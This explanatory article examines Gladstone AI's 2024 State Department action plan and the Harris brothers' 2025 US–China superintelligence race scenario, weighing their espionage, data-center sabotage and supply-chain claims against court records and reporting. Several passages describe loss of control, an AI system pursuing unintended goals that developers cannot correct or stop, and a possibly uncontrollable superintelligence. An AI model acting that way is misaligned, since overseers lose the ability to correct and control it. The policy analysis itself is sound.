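# Jeremie and Edouard Harris's US–China superintelligence race scenario on The Joe Rogan Experience (2025)

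## Gladstone AI, its 2024 action plan and the 2025 episode

On 25 April 2025 the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, appeared on episode 2311 of The Joe Rogan Experience to describe how the United States could lose a race with China to build superintelligence. They argued that China already spies successfully on every leading American AI lab and that American data centers are easy to sabotage. They concluded that a US superintelligence project would have to guard against both threats while disrupting its Chinese rival. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report they had published three days earlier, makes the same case at length. The brothers had appeared on the program once before. Their first large report, a 2024 plan for the US State Department, had recommended a rather different policy.

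Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than the smartest humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. In Speak's *#2311*, a machine-made transcript of the episode, the brothers compare the gap to the one between an adult and a toddler, and ask how the toddler would control the adult. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They take enormous computing power to produce but very little to copy, so a thief who gets them can run the model without paying to train it.

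### The brothers and their company

Jeremie Harris is Gladstone's chief executive and Edouard is its chief technology officer. According to Penguin Random House's author biography, *Jeremie Harris*, Jeremie researched quantum mechanics before founding SharpestMinds, a marketplace for AI mentorship. Both brothers left academia for start-ups. They ran an AI company that went through the Silicon Valley incubator Y Combinator when Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, led it.

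The Harris brothers turned to national security after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. In GZERO's 2024 interview *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris said that the method behind GPT-3 looked likely to keep working at larger scale, and that friends at the frontier labs had helped persuade the brothers. They founded Gladstone with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, and started briefing the US government in 2021. The brothers told TIME, in *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, that officials at many early briefings agreed the risks were significant but said another department should deal with them. Late in 2021, Gladstone found a willing office in the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which handles chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

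Gladstone, a firm of four people in 2024, sells briefings and research to government. The State Department paid it $250,000 for the 2024 plan. In June 2025 the Air Force awarded it a larger contract for work on using AI in flight testing. Federal Compass' *Air Force Award*, a commercial listing of federal contract data, shows a ceiling of $5 million, a single bidder and $720,000 committed so far. The company therefore has a commercial interest in officials taking AI risk seriously. TIME pointed out that the 2024 plan recommended heavy spending on educating officials about AI, which is Gladstone's business. Still, $250,000 is not much for more than a year's work by three people.

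### The 2024 action plan

The State Department bureau invited bids in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Gladstone won the contract. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) delivered their plan, *Defense in Depth*, on 26 February 2024, and it became public on 11 March. They had worked on it for thirteen months and talked to more than 200 people: officials in the US, British and Canadian governments, cloud companies, AI safety organizations, security experts, and formal and informal contacts inside the frontier labs. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that these included skeptics of AI risk, and that weapons experts from across the US government had tried to find flaws in the recommendations.

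On the report's first page, Harris and colleagues stated that the views were their own and did not reflect those of the State Department or the US government, so headlines about a "government-commissioned" report could mislead. The department did not answer TIME's questions about the report or about whether it had added AI to the list of dangers the bureau monitors.

The plan concerned two dangers, weaponization and loss of control. Weaponization meant people using advanced AI to design or carry out catastrophic biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or to direct swarms of robots. Loss of control meant developers being unable to correct or stop an AI system that pursued goals they did not intend. Harris and colleagues argued that competition between the labs made both dangers worse, because a company racing to be first has little immediate reason to spend on safety or security. They also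 warned that a foreign power could steal a poorly guarded American model and use it against the United States. That warning takes up one sentence of the 2024 summary but was the center of the brothers' case a year later.

In the first one to three years of the action plan, the executive branch would tighten export controls on AI chips, set up an observatory to track the field and impose interim safeguards on developers. Meanwhile, the government would train its staff, draw up contingency plans and fund safety research. Congress would then create a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to write rules and issue licenses, and would establish civil and criminal liability for AI harms. The last steps would be a treaty, an international AI agency and joint controls on the supply of chips.

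Harris and colleagues proposed judging how strict the rules should be by the "AI breakout timeline", the time an actor starting from scratch would need to train a system equal to the current best. Their worked example aimed to keep that time at 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, under worst-case assumptions.

The licensing scheme was based on computing power, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer would need government permission to train and deploy a model above one threshold, and training above a higher threshold would be illegal. The regulator could raise the limits as evidence of safety grew, or lower them if existing models proved to have dangerous abilities. TIME reported that the plan also urged the authorities to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail as a possible penalty,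 and raised the idea of blocking research that makes training more efficient, since such research would undermine any limit on computing power.

The most detailed public reading came from the AI policy writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, set the plan's example thresholds against the ones he thought defensible:

| Tier | Example threshold in the plan (operations) | Treatment, as Mowshowitz read it | Threshold he preferred |
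|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10²³ | Developer must test the model; a score of 70% on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, moves it up a tier | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 10²⁴ | Strict safeguards; developer must protect the weights and may not publish them | 10²⁵ at the lowest, more likely 10²⁶ |
| 4 | 10²⁵ | Too dangerous to develop for now | 10²⁷ at the lowest, more likely 10²⁸ |

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. On these numbers, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra were already in the forbidden tier a year after GPT-4's release. TIME, however, had described the example cap as just above the computing power used to train those models.

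### Criticism and replies

Mowshowitz shared most of Gladstone's worries and approved of the tiers. He thought the thresholds were far too low, and that a regime that began by banning models already in use was not politically viable. Gladstone replied beneath his essay that every number illustrated how a regulator might calculate a limit, that the report said so in several places, and that any fixed figure would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but said people would treat the numbers as proposals anyway. He was surely right, since figures in a report for the State Department are soon read that way.

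Mowshowitz also criticized the plan's most alarming evidence, which consisted of remarks by unnamed lab employees. Three worried people out of 200 might simply be the three most worried, he wrote, and he wanted to know what share of interviewees thought their lab was unprepared. He judged that the report would not persuade an informed skeptic, and he found no explanation of why China would sign the proposed treaty or what would happen if it refused.

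Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to ban training runs without an outside shock. US policy at the time used computing thresholds to trigger extra reporting and oversight, not to prohibit training. Allen also asked whether open-source developers would just move to Europe if the US banned publishing weights. Edouard Harris conceded that open source is generally good for the world and said the team had spent a long time looking for an alternative. He defended the ban by arguing that users who have a model's weights can cheaply strip its safety limits, and that nobody can recall the copies.

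Other responses to the plan were kinder. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, saw "a lot of hype" but also real threats, in TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024). *AI Safety Action Plan*, an early post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, was warm, though its writer had finished only the summary and skimmed the rest. CNN also covered the plan, in Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*.

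In May 2024 the brothers first appeared on Rogan's program, in episode 2156. By then their interviews were drawing attention for what they suggested about lab security. The Washington Times (2024) reported in June that Gladstone had heard of researchers running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. Beall had already left the company to start a political action committee for AI safety legislation, and the two brothers wrote the next report alone.

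### The 2025 report

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) asked what a government-backed effort to build ASI would need to succeed. They spent twelve months on the question and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence officers, former state hackers, lab researchers and executives, data center builders and constitutional lawyers. They also spoke to dozens of congressional offices.

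In November 2024 the Harris brothers toured a working data center that housed AI clusters for one of the giant cloud companies. Former members of elite special forces units and intelligence professionals went with them and examined the building as attackers would, asking who made the fire alarms and which construction company had won the contract. The 2024 plan had lacked an inspection of a physical site by people with experience of attacking similar ones.

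The public version runs to 62 pages, with many passages redacted. Harris and Harris randomized the length of each gap so that readers could not guess the missing words. They had a sensible reason for the cuts, since some passages described cheap ways to wreck an expensive facility, but the cuts make the report much harder to assess. In places it gives the price of an attack and the damage it would do but not the method, and it identifies most of the witnesses only by their former occupations. Mowshowitz's complaint about the 2024 evidence applies here too, and the redactions make it harder to answer. The brothers told Billy Perrigo of TIME that the full version had circulated inside the Trump White House. Perrigo noted in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the White House did not respond to a request for comment.

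### From licensing labs to a national project

The Harrises repeated much of their 2024 material in 2025. They relayed the complaints of lab insiders again, including a researcher's story of a running joke that the researcher's employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all of it. They again compared advanced AI to weapons of mass destruction and supported export controls. They also returned to loss of control, acknowledging in the 2025 report that superintelligence may turn out to be uncontrollable and saying that this should be a huge factor in US strategy.

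The 2024 action plan treated the race as the problem. It proposed caps on training to slow every developer down until safety research caught up, and a treaty to bring in other countries. In 2025 Harris and Harris wrote that the race to superintelligence "is already on" and asked how America could win it. They considered private labs, which the 2024 plan would have licensed, too leaky to be trusted with the work. Weaponization had been one of the two dangers in the 2024 plan, but a key objective of the project they imagined in 2025 was to develop AI-powered means of disabling an adversary's capabilities.

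Events between the two reports explain part of the change. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had recently fired, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting superintelligence within the decade and a government takeover of the research. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI, named after the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. The brothers had already encountered the idea while researching the 2024 plan. They recalled that a researcher took Jeremie aside on a lab tour and asked him to recommend nationalizing frontier AI, which they considered too extreme at the time.

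Perrigo wrote that the 2025 report, though hawkish in tone, argues neither for nor against a national project. That is literally true, since many of its recommendations would apply with or without one. But the introduction is hard to read as neutral, because in it Harris and Harris call ASI a historic opportunity for America and insist that it be built in and controlled from the United States.

### The scenario and its audience

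Harris and Harris described a danger that they attributed to national security professionals among their interviewees. A US frontier lab comes noticeably close to building ASI. China, watching from inside the lab, steals what it needs to reproduce the work. It then sabotages the lab's further efforts in ways that are hard to trace and gives the stolen technology to Chinese companies to finish. As a result, the lab that expected to win by moving fastest loses at the last minute. Harris and Harris called this "a very real possibility" and did not assign it a probability. To prevent it, they wanted new data centers with security designed in from the start, and a project tied to offensive operations against rival efforts. Even if the United States built ASI first, it might not be able to control it.

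On the program, the brothers began with timing, citing a finding by METR, a lab that evaluates AI systems, that AI could complete about half the time research tasks that take a person an hour, and that the length of such tasks was doubling every four months. From this they projected month-long tasks by 2027. A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, or between seven and eight doublings from one hour. At four months each, those doublings would end in the autumn of 2027, which fits the projection but depends entirely on the pace holding. The brothers added that people in the labs considered human-level AI plausible, though not certain, by 2027 or 2028. The brothers themselves expected superintelligence very quickly afterwards.

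Rogan's podcast is among the most popular in the world, so the interview probably brought the scenario to far more people than read the report. The report received little press coverage, less than in 2024. Perrigo's article was the main piece of reporting. Raw Story's *'Brutal gut-punch'* retold it and called the report government-sponsored, although Perrigo had written only that Gladstone consults for the government. The OECD logged the story in its monitor of AI incidents as *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks* (2025). It classed the story as a hazard because no harm had yet occurred. The articles in the entry included Raw Story's version and a repost of TIME's.

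The brothers discussed the report at greater length in The Cognitive Revolution's episode *Securing Superintelligence* and returned to the race with China in Limitless' *U.S. vs China's Race to Superintelligence*. In February 2026 Jeremie Harris was still discussing superhuman AI and the difficulty of US–China coordination, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Approaching the AI Event Horizon*. Prince William County, Virginia, also posted the report on its website among its papers on data centers.

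## Is China stealing from every leading US lab?

On Rogan's program, the Harris brothers said that China successfully spies on every top American lab. They were slightly more careful in their 2025 report, writing that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier labs, and that other powers probably have too. They didn't specify in either place what the spies get. Penetration could mean an informant passing on gossip, a leak of research ideas or the theft of a finished model's weights, and the damage would differ enormously between them.

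Later in the report the brothers go further and advise readers to assume that Beijing knows every algorithmic secret the US labs know and has already passed them to Chinese companies. In a footnote they admit they have no specific information about which companies, but guess Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance, and perhaps DeepSeek.

The evidence they offer is of very uneven quality:

| Evidence | Kind of source | What it supports |
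|---|---|---|
| An engineer's thefts from Google | Court record | An insider took chip and data center designs |
| Salt Typhoon's intrusions into telecom companies | Official finding | Chinese state hackers can breach large US companies |
| Theft of a Microsoft cryptographic key | Official finding | Chinese state hackers can breach a cloud provider |
| Spearphishing of OpenAI staff | Named source (OpenAI) | An attempt, which failed |
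| Unpublished Google research reaching Chinese universities | Anonymous interview | A leak from one company |
| Security holes at OpenAI | Anonymous interview | An employee could have stolen weights |
| A former defense official's view of the labs | Anonymous interview | Severe penetration of all of them |
| The "leading Chinese AI lab" joke | Anecdote | Some staff expected spying |
| The Berkeley power cut | Anecdote | Beijing keeps watch on students |

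Only the former defense official's view covers every lab.

### The Google case

Harris and Harris wrote that a former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets and siphoned them to Chinese firms. In April 2025 the engineer, Linwei Ding, had been accused but not yet tried. The US Department of Justice's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, gives the prosecution's account. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account. During the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another, with himself as chief executive. He promised investors an AI supercomputer based on a modified copy of Google's technology. In December 2023 he moved the files onto his own computer, and he resigned within two weeks.

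The files described Google's custom AI chips, the software that links thousands of them into one machine, and a specialized network card. The files would help someone build a data center for training large models. The department's list of stolen secrets does not include any model weights.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. For the espionage counts, prosecutors had to prove that Ding intended or knew that the thefts would benefit a foreign government. They pointed to his application to a state-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, in which he promised to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to an international level. They also argued that he meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government. The defense replied that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according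 to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. He wrote that the evidence merely suggested an intent "to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). On 1 September Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing.

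In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the company Ding founded, and four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, an investor in Chinese start-ups. It accused them of taking part in or supporting the theft. Voice of America's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the law it used applies to foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of trade secrets. The sanctions therefore do not establish the link to Beijing that was missing at trial.

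The case supports the brothers on security but not on the Chinese state's role. The ruling called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet Ding kept copying files for almost a year. A trained agent would presumably have done better. But this theft, the best-documented one of American AI technology for use in China, looks like a private attempt to get rich, on the evidence the court heard. Prosecutors also said Ding moved the files to his own account and computer, which falls short of siphoning them to Chinese firms. The acquittal does not rule out a state role, because prosecutors had to meet the criminal standard of proof and intelligence agencies act on much less, but it does mean the case is not proven state espionage.

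### Hackers at the labs and elsewhere

Spearphishing means sending someone a tailored message that tricks them into opening a malicious file or giving up a password. Harris and Harris wrote that a Chinese group called "Diplomatic Specter" had been spearphishing OpenAI employees. In the October 2024 update on influence and cyber operations that they link to, OpenAI calls the group SweetSpecter and describes the attempt as unsuccessful. Diplomatic Specter is a security firm's name for a different campaign, aimed at governments. The wrong name is a minor error, but omitting that the attack failed matters more because the brothers claim that the spying succeeds.

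OpenAI did suffer a breach in 2023. The New York Times reported the following year that a hacker had entered an internal forum and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They did not tell the FBI, and that gives some support to the brothers' complaint that officials know too little about what happens in the labs.

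The official findings concern other industries. In December 2024 the White House said that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, had breached nine telecommunications firms. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that other Chinese state hackers had recently broken into the computers of senior Treasury officials. The Treasury then sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe, a Chinese cybersecurity company involved with Salt Typhoon, according to Dark Reading. In the Microsoft case, a federal review board found that Chinese hackers had used a stolen key to read senior US officials' email.

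These intrusions show that China is able and willing to break into well-defended American organizations, which is a good reason to expect its hackers to target the AI labs too. But they don't establish that any attack on a lab succeeded, let alone that every leading lab was breached.

### What unnamed insiders told the brothers

Harris and Harris relied on unnamed sources for evidence from inside the labs. One former OpenAI researcher described two security holes. The first let users reach sensitive material, including the weights of the company's most valuable model. The second would have let any employee copy weights off the company's servers undetected. The researcher said that staff had flagged both problems, that the company left them open for months, and that he did not know whether it ever fixed them. The brothers inferred that if they had heard of the holes, China probably had too.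 That is a fair worry, but the researcher's account does not show that anyone stole the weights.

A former senior intelligence official told the Harrises of non-public cases in which unpublished Google research had reached China and become widely available to university students there. This is a more specific allegation of actual loss, though undated, and a leak of research papers is far less serious than the loss of a model. The former defense official, who had long counterintelligence experience, said all the labs were almost certainly severely penetrated. The brothers did not disclose what the official had seen or whether it covered each lab. Lab insiders from the 2024 investigation make the strongest allegation in the same report, that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

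Successful espionage leaves few public traces, and people who know about it often cannot give their names, so the lack of documents is not strong evidence that the brothers are wrong. Still, readers cannot check the most important testimony. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a Chinese theft of a frontier lab's weights.

The labs' own documents make such a theft plausible. In May 2025, a month after the episode, Anthropic adopted stricter protections for the weights of its newest model, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time expressly did not require them to stop state programs that specifically targeted the company. The evidence for weak defenses is much stronger than the evidence for completed thefts, and the brothers tend to move from the first claim to the second without acknowledging the difference.

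### The personnel argument

The brothers worry that staff could pass on valuable ideas without copying any files, which stronger computer security would not prevent. Researchers told them that a single algorithmic insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. In the report's hypothetical example, a thief who had the insight would spend $1 billion to train a model that costs $10 billion with public methods.

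The brothers said on air that "double-digit percentages" of lab staff are Chinese nationals or have ties to the mainland. In the report, a senior researcher at a leading lab estimates that well over half of frontier researchers are foreign-born and that "a pretty high portion" of employees are Chinese nationals. The labs do not publish such figures. The nearest public count is the think tank MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker*, which covered researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top tier of those working at US institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. MacroPolo counted universities as well as companies, and where someone took a first degree does not establish their nationality, but the brothers' double-digit claim is plausible.

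Harris and Harris argued that China's Ministry of State Security systematically exploits such ties. Intelligence professionals told them that the pressure starts with small punishments for relatives in China, such as restricted healthcare or a blocked career, and escalates to seizing assets, then to imprisonment, disappearance and intimidation on American soil. Several former officers said the ministry selects people by Chinese ethnicity more than by nationality, which would make US citizens of Chinese descent targets too.

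Independent evidence supports some of this. In December 2024, for example, a man pleaded guilty to helping run an undeclared Chinese police station in Manhattan. But public cases of this kind mostly involve dissidents and fugitives, and the brothers gave no example of a lab researcher whom Beijing had coerced.

Their most vivid story came from a former senior national security executive. A power cut in Oakland knocked out the internet on most of the Berkeley campus, and a dormitory's resident assistant told counterintelligence staff that the Chinese students were panicking. The executive said the students had to check in at set times, and if they missed a check-in, a mother's insulin might not arrive. The story passed from the students through the resident assistant and the counterintelligence staff before the executive told it to the brothers, who gave no date or second source. The students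 could also have been frightened for more ordinary reasons, such as being cut off from home. Even if every detail is right, the story is about control of students, and concluding that they or lab employees spy takes a further step.

The brothers said on the program that Chinese people abroad are the main victims of this pressure. They wrote in the report that Chinese researchers have been invaluable to American technology for generations and are invaluable to frontier AI today. But they wanted a national project to examine its staff's travel, monitor their communications, inspect their personal phones and check where their relatives live.

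### Can a lab refuse to hire on these grounds?

The brothers say private employers cannot legally turn people away because of ties to China. This is largely right for a lab acting on its own initiative. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with 15 or more staff from rejecting someone because of race or national origin, so a lab that refused applicants for being ethnically Chinese would break the law.

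The Supreme Court held in 1973, in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing*, that Title VII's ban on national-origin discrimination does not in itself cover discrimination by citizenship. The Immigration and Nationality Act restricts hiring based on citizenship, but it protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents, not people on temporary work visas. A lab that rejected Chinese citizens who need visas would still be taking a considerable risk, because a rule against citizens of one country closely resembles national-origin discrimination, and federal courts in California have allowed noncitizens to sue private employers under an older civil rights statute, Section 1981.

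Congress also wrote a national security exception into Title VII. An employer may reject an applicant who has not met a security requirement that the government imposes on the job under a statute or executive order. Defense contractors rely on this exception when a job requires a clearance. A lab cannot invoke it based only on its own suspicions, but the government could create the requirement. Harris and Harris proposed roughly that, through an executive order linking new background checks to participation in the project and authorizing labs to hire and dismiss people based on the results. They acknowledged that the order would face constitutional obstacles.

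### Discrimination and lost talent

The United States has already searched hard for Chinese spies among its scientists through the China Initiative, a program against economic espionage that the Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022. Several of its cases against academics failed. When the department ended the program, officials conceded that it had fed a perception that they viewed people with ties to China differently. Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023) and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country.

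Researchers who leave the US can help its rival. In 1950 US officials revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California whom they suspected of communist sympathies. Qian went to China in 1955 and led its missile program. A purge of the AI labs could drive more people to China, taking with them the algorithmic secrets the purge was meant to protect.

Harris and Harris accepted that vetting would exclude some able people and slow the project. To retain talent, they proposed expanding a program that lets national laboratories employ foreigners with limited access. They also expected many researchers to put up with surveillance because they see superintelligence as a calling. They said less about fairness. Their description of Chinese researchers as victims is humane, but losing a job because a relative lives in Shanghai would punish those researchers a second time.

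Labs could instead monitor what all employees do. Ding's ancestry was a poor clue because many honest engineers share it. His mass uploads and secret second job were much better clues, and a lab can look for both without asking where anyone's parents live. Monitoring would not catch a coerced researcher who explains an idea over dinner, which is the brothers' best reason for wanting more than monitoring, but background checks might not catch that researcher either.

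### Distillation

The largest documented transfer of American AI capability to China has come through distillation, which doesn't require spies. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic had said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

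Distillation gives the copier only a model's answers, while stealing the weights gives them the whole model at once, possibly before its release. A distiller still needs a capable model of its own and the chips to train it, and the result usually imitates the original well in the areas the questions covered and less well elsewhere. A distiller also cannot question a model the lab keeps to itself. The lab can see the traffic and close the accounts, but it cannot recall stolen weights.

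Distillation is a common technique and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks in July 2026, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as standard practice. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in November, Reuters reported that one unnamed US official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

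The advisory therefore supports the broader complaint that Chinese companies take what they can from American labs, but adds little support to the claim that spies have penetrated all of those labs. It may even count slightly against the strongest version of that claim. Harris and Harris assumed that the labs' algorithmic secrets had already reached companies such as Alibaba and probably DeepSeek. Companies with all those secrets would have less need to collect answers through fake accounts. They might still find the answers useful, though, and Chinese intelligence may not share everything it steals.

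The brothers urged the government to give labs regular intelligence about threats. The White House has since committed to sharing intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

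## How exposed are American data centers and their supply chains?

A rival that cannot steal an American AI model might still stop Americans from finishing one. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips and the power and cooling to run them. The Harris brothers argued that a saboteur could disable a data center full of these chips for the price of a car. They also warned that many of the parts in these data centers come from China, or from Taiwan, which China claims.

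### The site visit

The best-known claim in the 2025 report is that $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for more than six months. The $2 billion is the value of the idle facility, not the cost of the damage. The Harrises based the claim on estimates from two people. A special forces operator told them that a strike on one key component would cost less than $20,000 if the attacker had the necessary parts. When asked how long repairs would take, the security lead of the data center they toured in November 2024 said, "A year? Six months at least."

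The brothers blacked out the component, the means of attack and much of their advice on defenses at their sources' request. Edouard Harris told The Cognitive Revolution that the weaknesses were still open in practically every data center. Without the redacted details, outsiders cannot judge whether the attack would work, whether the budget covers planning and people, or whether a spare part in a warehouse would shorten the outage. The security lead's answer is the most credible evidence, since he knew the building and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but he was guessing on the spot. On the podcast the brothers spoke of a $10 billion facility and an outage of about a year, so either they meant a different site or their account had become more dramatic.

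They also reported that simple, inexpensive additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack. If so, data center owners could fix this weakness without waiting for a national project.

Public cases partly support the brothers' concerns. In 2013 unknown attackers damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. The utility rerouted power, avoided a large blackout and finished repairs in 27 days. A data center with a single critical component might not recover so quickly, but a lab that keeps copies of its work elsewhere would lose time and computing power but keep the model. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon said that drones had struck two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The brothers were less worried about open attacks like these than about sub-threshold action, meaning sabotage that stays below the level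 that would provoke war. Nobody appears to have publicly documented a foreign state disabling an American data center in that way.

Harris and Harris wanted data center defenses strong enough that an attacker would need a large operation, which US intelligence could trace and the government could respond to. They recommended that people with experience of such attacks test new designs, starting with prototypes as small as a single chip.

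### Chinese transformers

Transformers, generators, backup power supplies and copper cables for American data centers often come from China or contain Chinese parts. Harris and Harris feared that Beijing could hold back or tamper with this equipment. They predicted that waiting times for Chinese equipment would "lengthen mysteriously" as China diverted it to its own AI projects. They added in a footnote that a clever government would never announce this, so the delays would look like ordinary shortages. The prediction is almost impossible to test because transformers were already scarce for ordinary reasons.

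They were more definite about tampering. They wrote that back-door electronics "are known to have been installed" in Chinese-made transformers, and linked to a story by the Christian broadcaster CBN. The public claim goes back to events in the summer of 2019, when the Energy Department diverted a Chinese-built transformer bound for Denver to search it for suspected malware, according to E&E News' *Trump's grid order blindsides electricity sector*. The transformer went to Sandia National Laboratories. Latham Saddler, a former director of intelligence programs at the National Security Council, later said that Sandia had found hardware that gave "somebody in China" the ability to switch it off. The security company KnowBe4 quotes him in its blog post *Hidden Threats in Our Power Grid*.

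Saddler's statement deserves some weight because he held a relevant post and spoke under his own name, but neither Sandia nor the Energy Department appears to have published a finding. Before Saddler spoke, specialists at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, had said there was not enough information to validate the claim, and a representative of the manufacturer, JSHP, had denied that its equipment contained a back door. Both responses are in Vice's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing 250 Ton Chinese Power Transformer*. People who believe the story disagree about which transformer it concerns. KnowBe4 describes the diverted one, while Control Global's *Do the Chinese “own” our electric grids and other infrastructures?* places the back doors in one already installed at a Colorado substation.

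Edouard Harris told The Cognitive Revolution that China's Trojans in American infrastructure were "publicly disclosed". That is broadly true of computer networks. In February 2024, US agencies said that a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport operators to prepare for disruption in a crisis. Their warning did not concern hardware hidden in transformers. For that, the brothers could accurately say only that a former official has alleged one such back door.

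A government can restrict Chinese grid equipment without proof of a back door, and the United States has a good deal of that equipment. Secure the Grid's *Chinese Transformer Complaint Filed with U.S. Government* quotes an Energy Department counterintelligence official who said in 2019 that more than 200 Chinese transformers had entered the US energy sector in ten years, after none before. The US intelligence director's office has assessed that China's lead in advanced grid components creates "cyber vulnerability risks", according to Control Global's *DNI identifies Chinese transformers as cyber vulnerable risks*.

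President Trump first ordered restrictions in May 2020, but the government suspended them the following January without fully implementing them. Trump issued a broader order, number 14420, in August 2026. The administration cited possible digital back doors and the growth of data centers as reasons for it, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Currents of Control*. The order covers purchases begun after 26 August and may also impose conditions on equipment already installed, according to Crowell & Moring's *Power Play*. The Energy Department has until 24 December to write the detailed rules, according to Orrick's *Executive Order Restricts U.S. Imports of Certain Bulk-Power System Equipment* (2026). The order does part of what the brothers asked for, but banning Chinese equipment does not create American factories to make replacements.

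### Chips made and packaged in Taiwan

Servers contain a small chip called a baseboard management controller, which monitors temperature, power and memory errors. It keeps running when the server is off and can read the low-level software that starts the machine, so whoever controls it has privileged access to the server. Harris and Harris wrote that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the world's supply, though Jeremie Harris said 80% on the podcast. They expected Chinese intelligence to target ASPEED but gave no evidence that it had succeeded.

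Their wider point about these chips has held up. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting a severe flaw in software that American Megatrends, a US company, makes for such controllers. The brothers wanted an American-made replacement simple enough for experts to audit, and the audit may matter more than where the chip is made.

Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the processors used for AI. Harris and Harris estimated that its Arizona factory could produce the equivalent of about 11.5 million Nvidia H100 chips a year, although it was mostly making iPhone chips. They started from 20,000 silicon wafers a month, assumed that 80% would be usable and counted 60 chips on each. They thought the tighter constraint was packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Using the same method, they estimated that all of TSMC's packaging plants, almost all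 of which are in Taiwan, could together package 11 million H100s a year.

The figure of 60 packaged H100s per wafer is probably about double the true number. Each H100 processor shares a silicon base with its memory, and that base is much larger than the processor, so industry estimates usually allow about 29 per wafer. Correcting the figure would strengthen the brothers' argument, because it would show a tighter packaging bottleneck.

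Progress since then has been slow. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Arizona-made wafer of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. The same month the American company Amkor broke ground on a packaging plant in Arizona and said production would start in early 2028. Harris and Harris had calculated that the plant's capacity would then be about a tenth of what TSMC was planning for that year. Although Intel can already package some AI chips in North America, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 would still cut off most of the supply. The brothers acknowledged that this would matter less if superintelligence arrived within about two years, because the United States probably already had enough chips to train it.

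### RAND's security levels and the calendar

To describe how well a lab would need to protect itself, Harris and Harris borrowed a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the research institute RAND published in 2024. Each level names the attackers that the defenses should withstand:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
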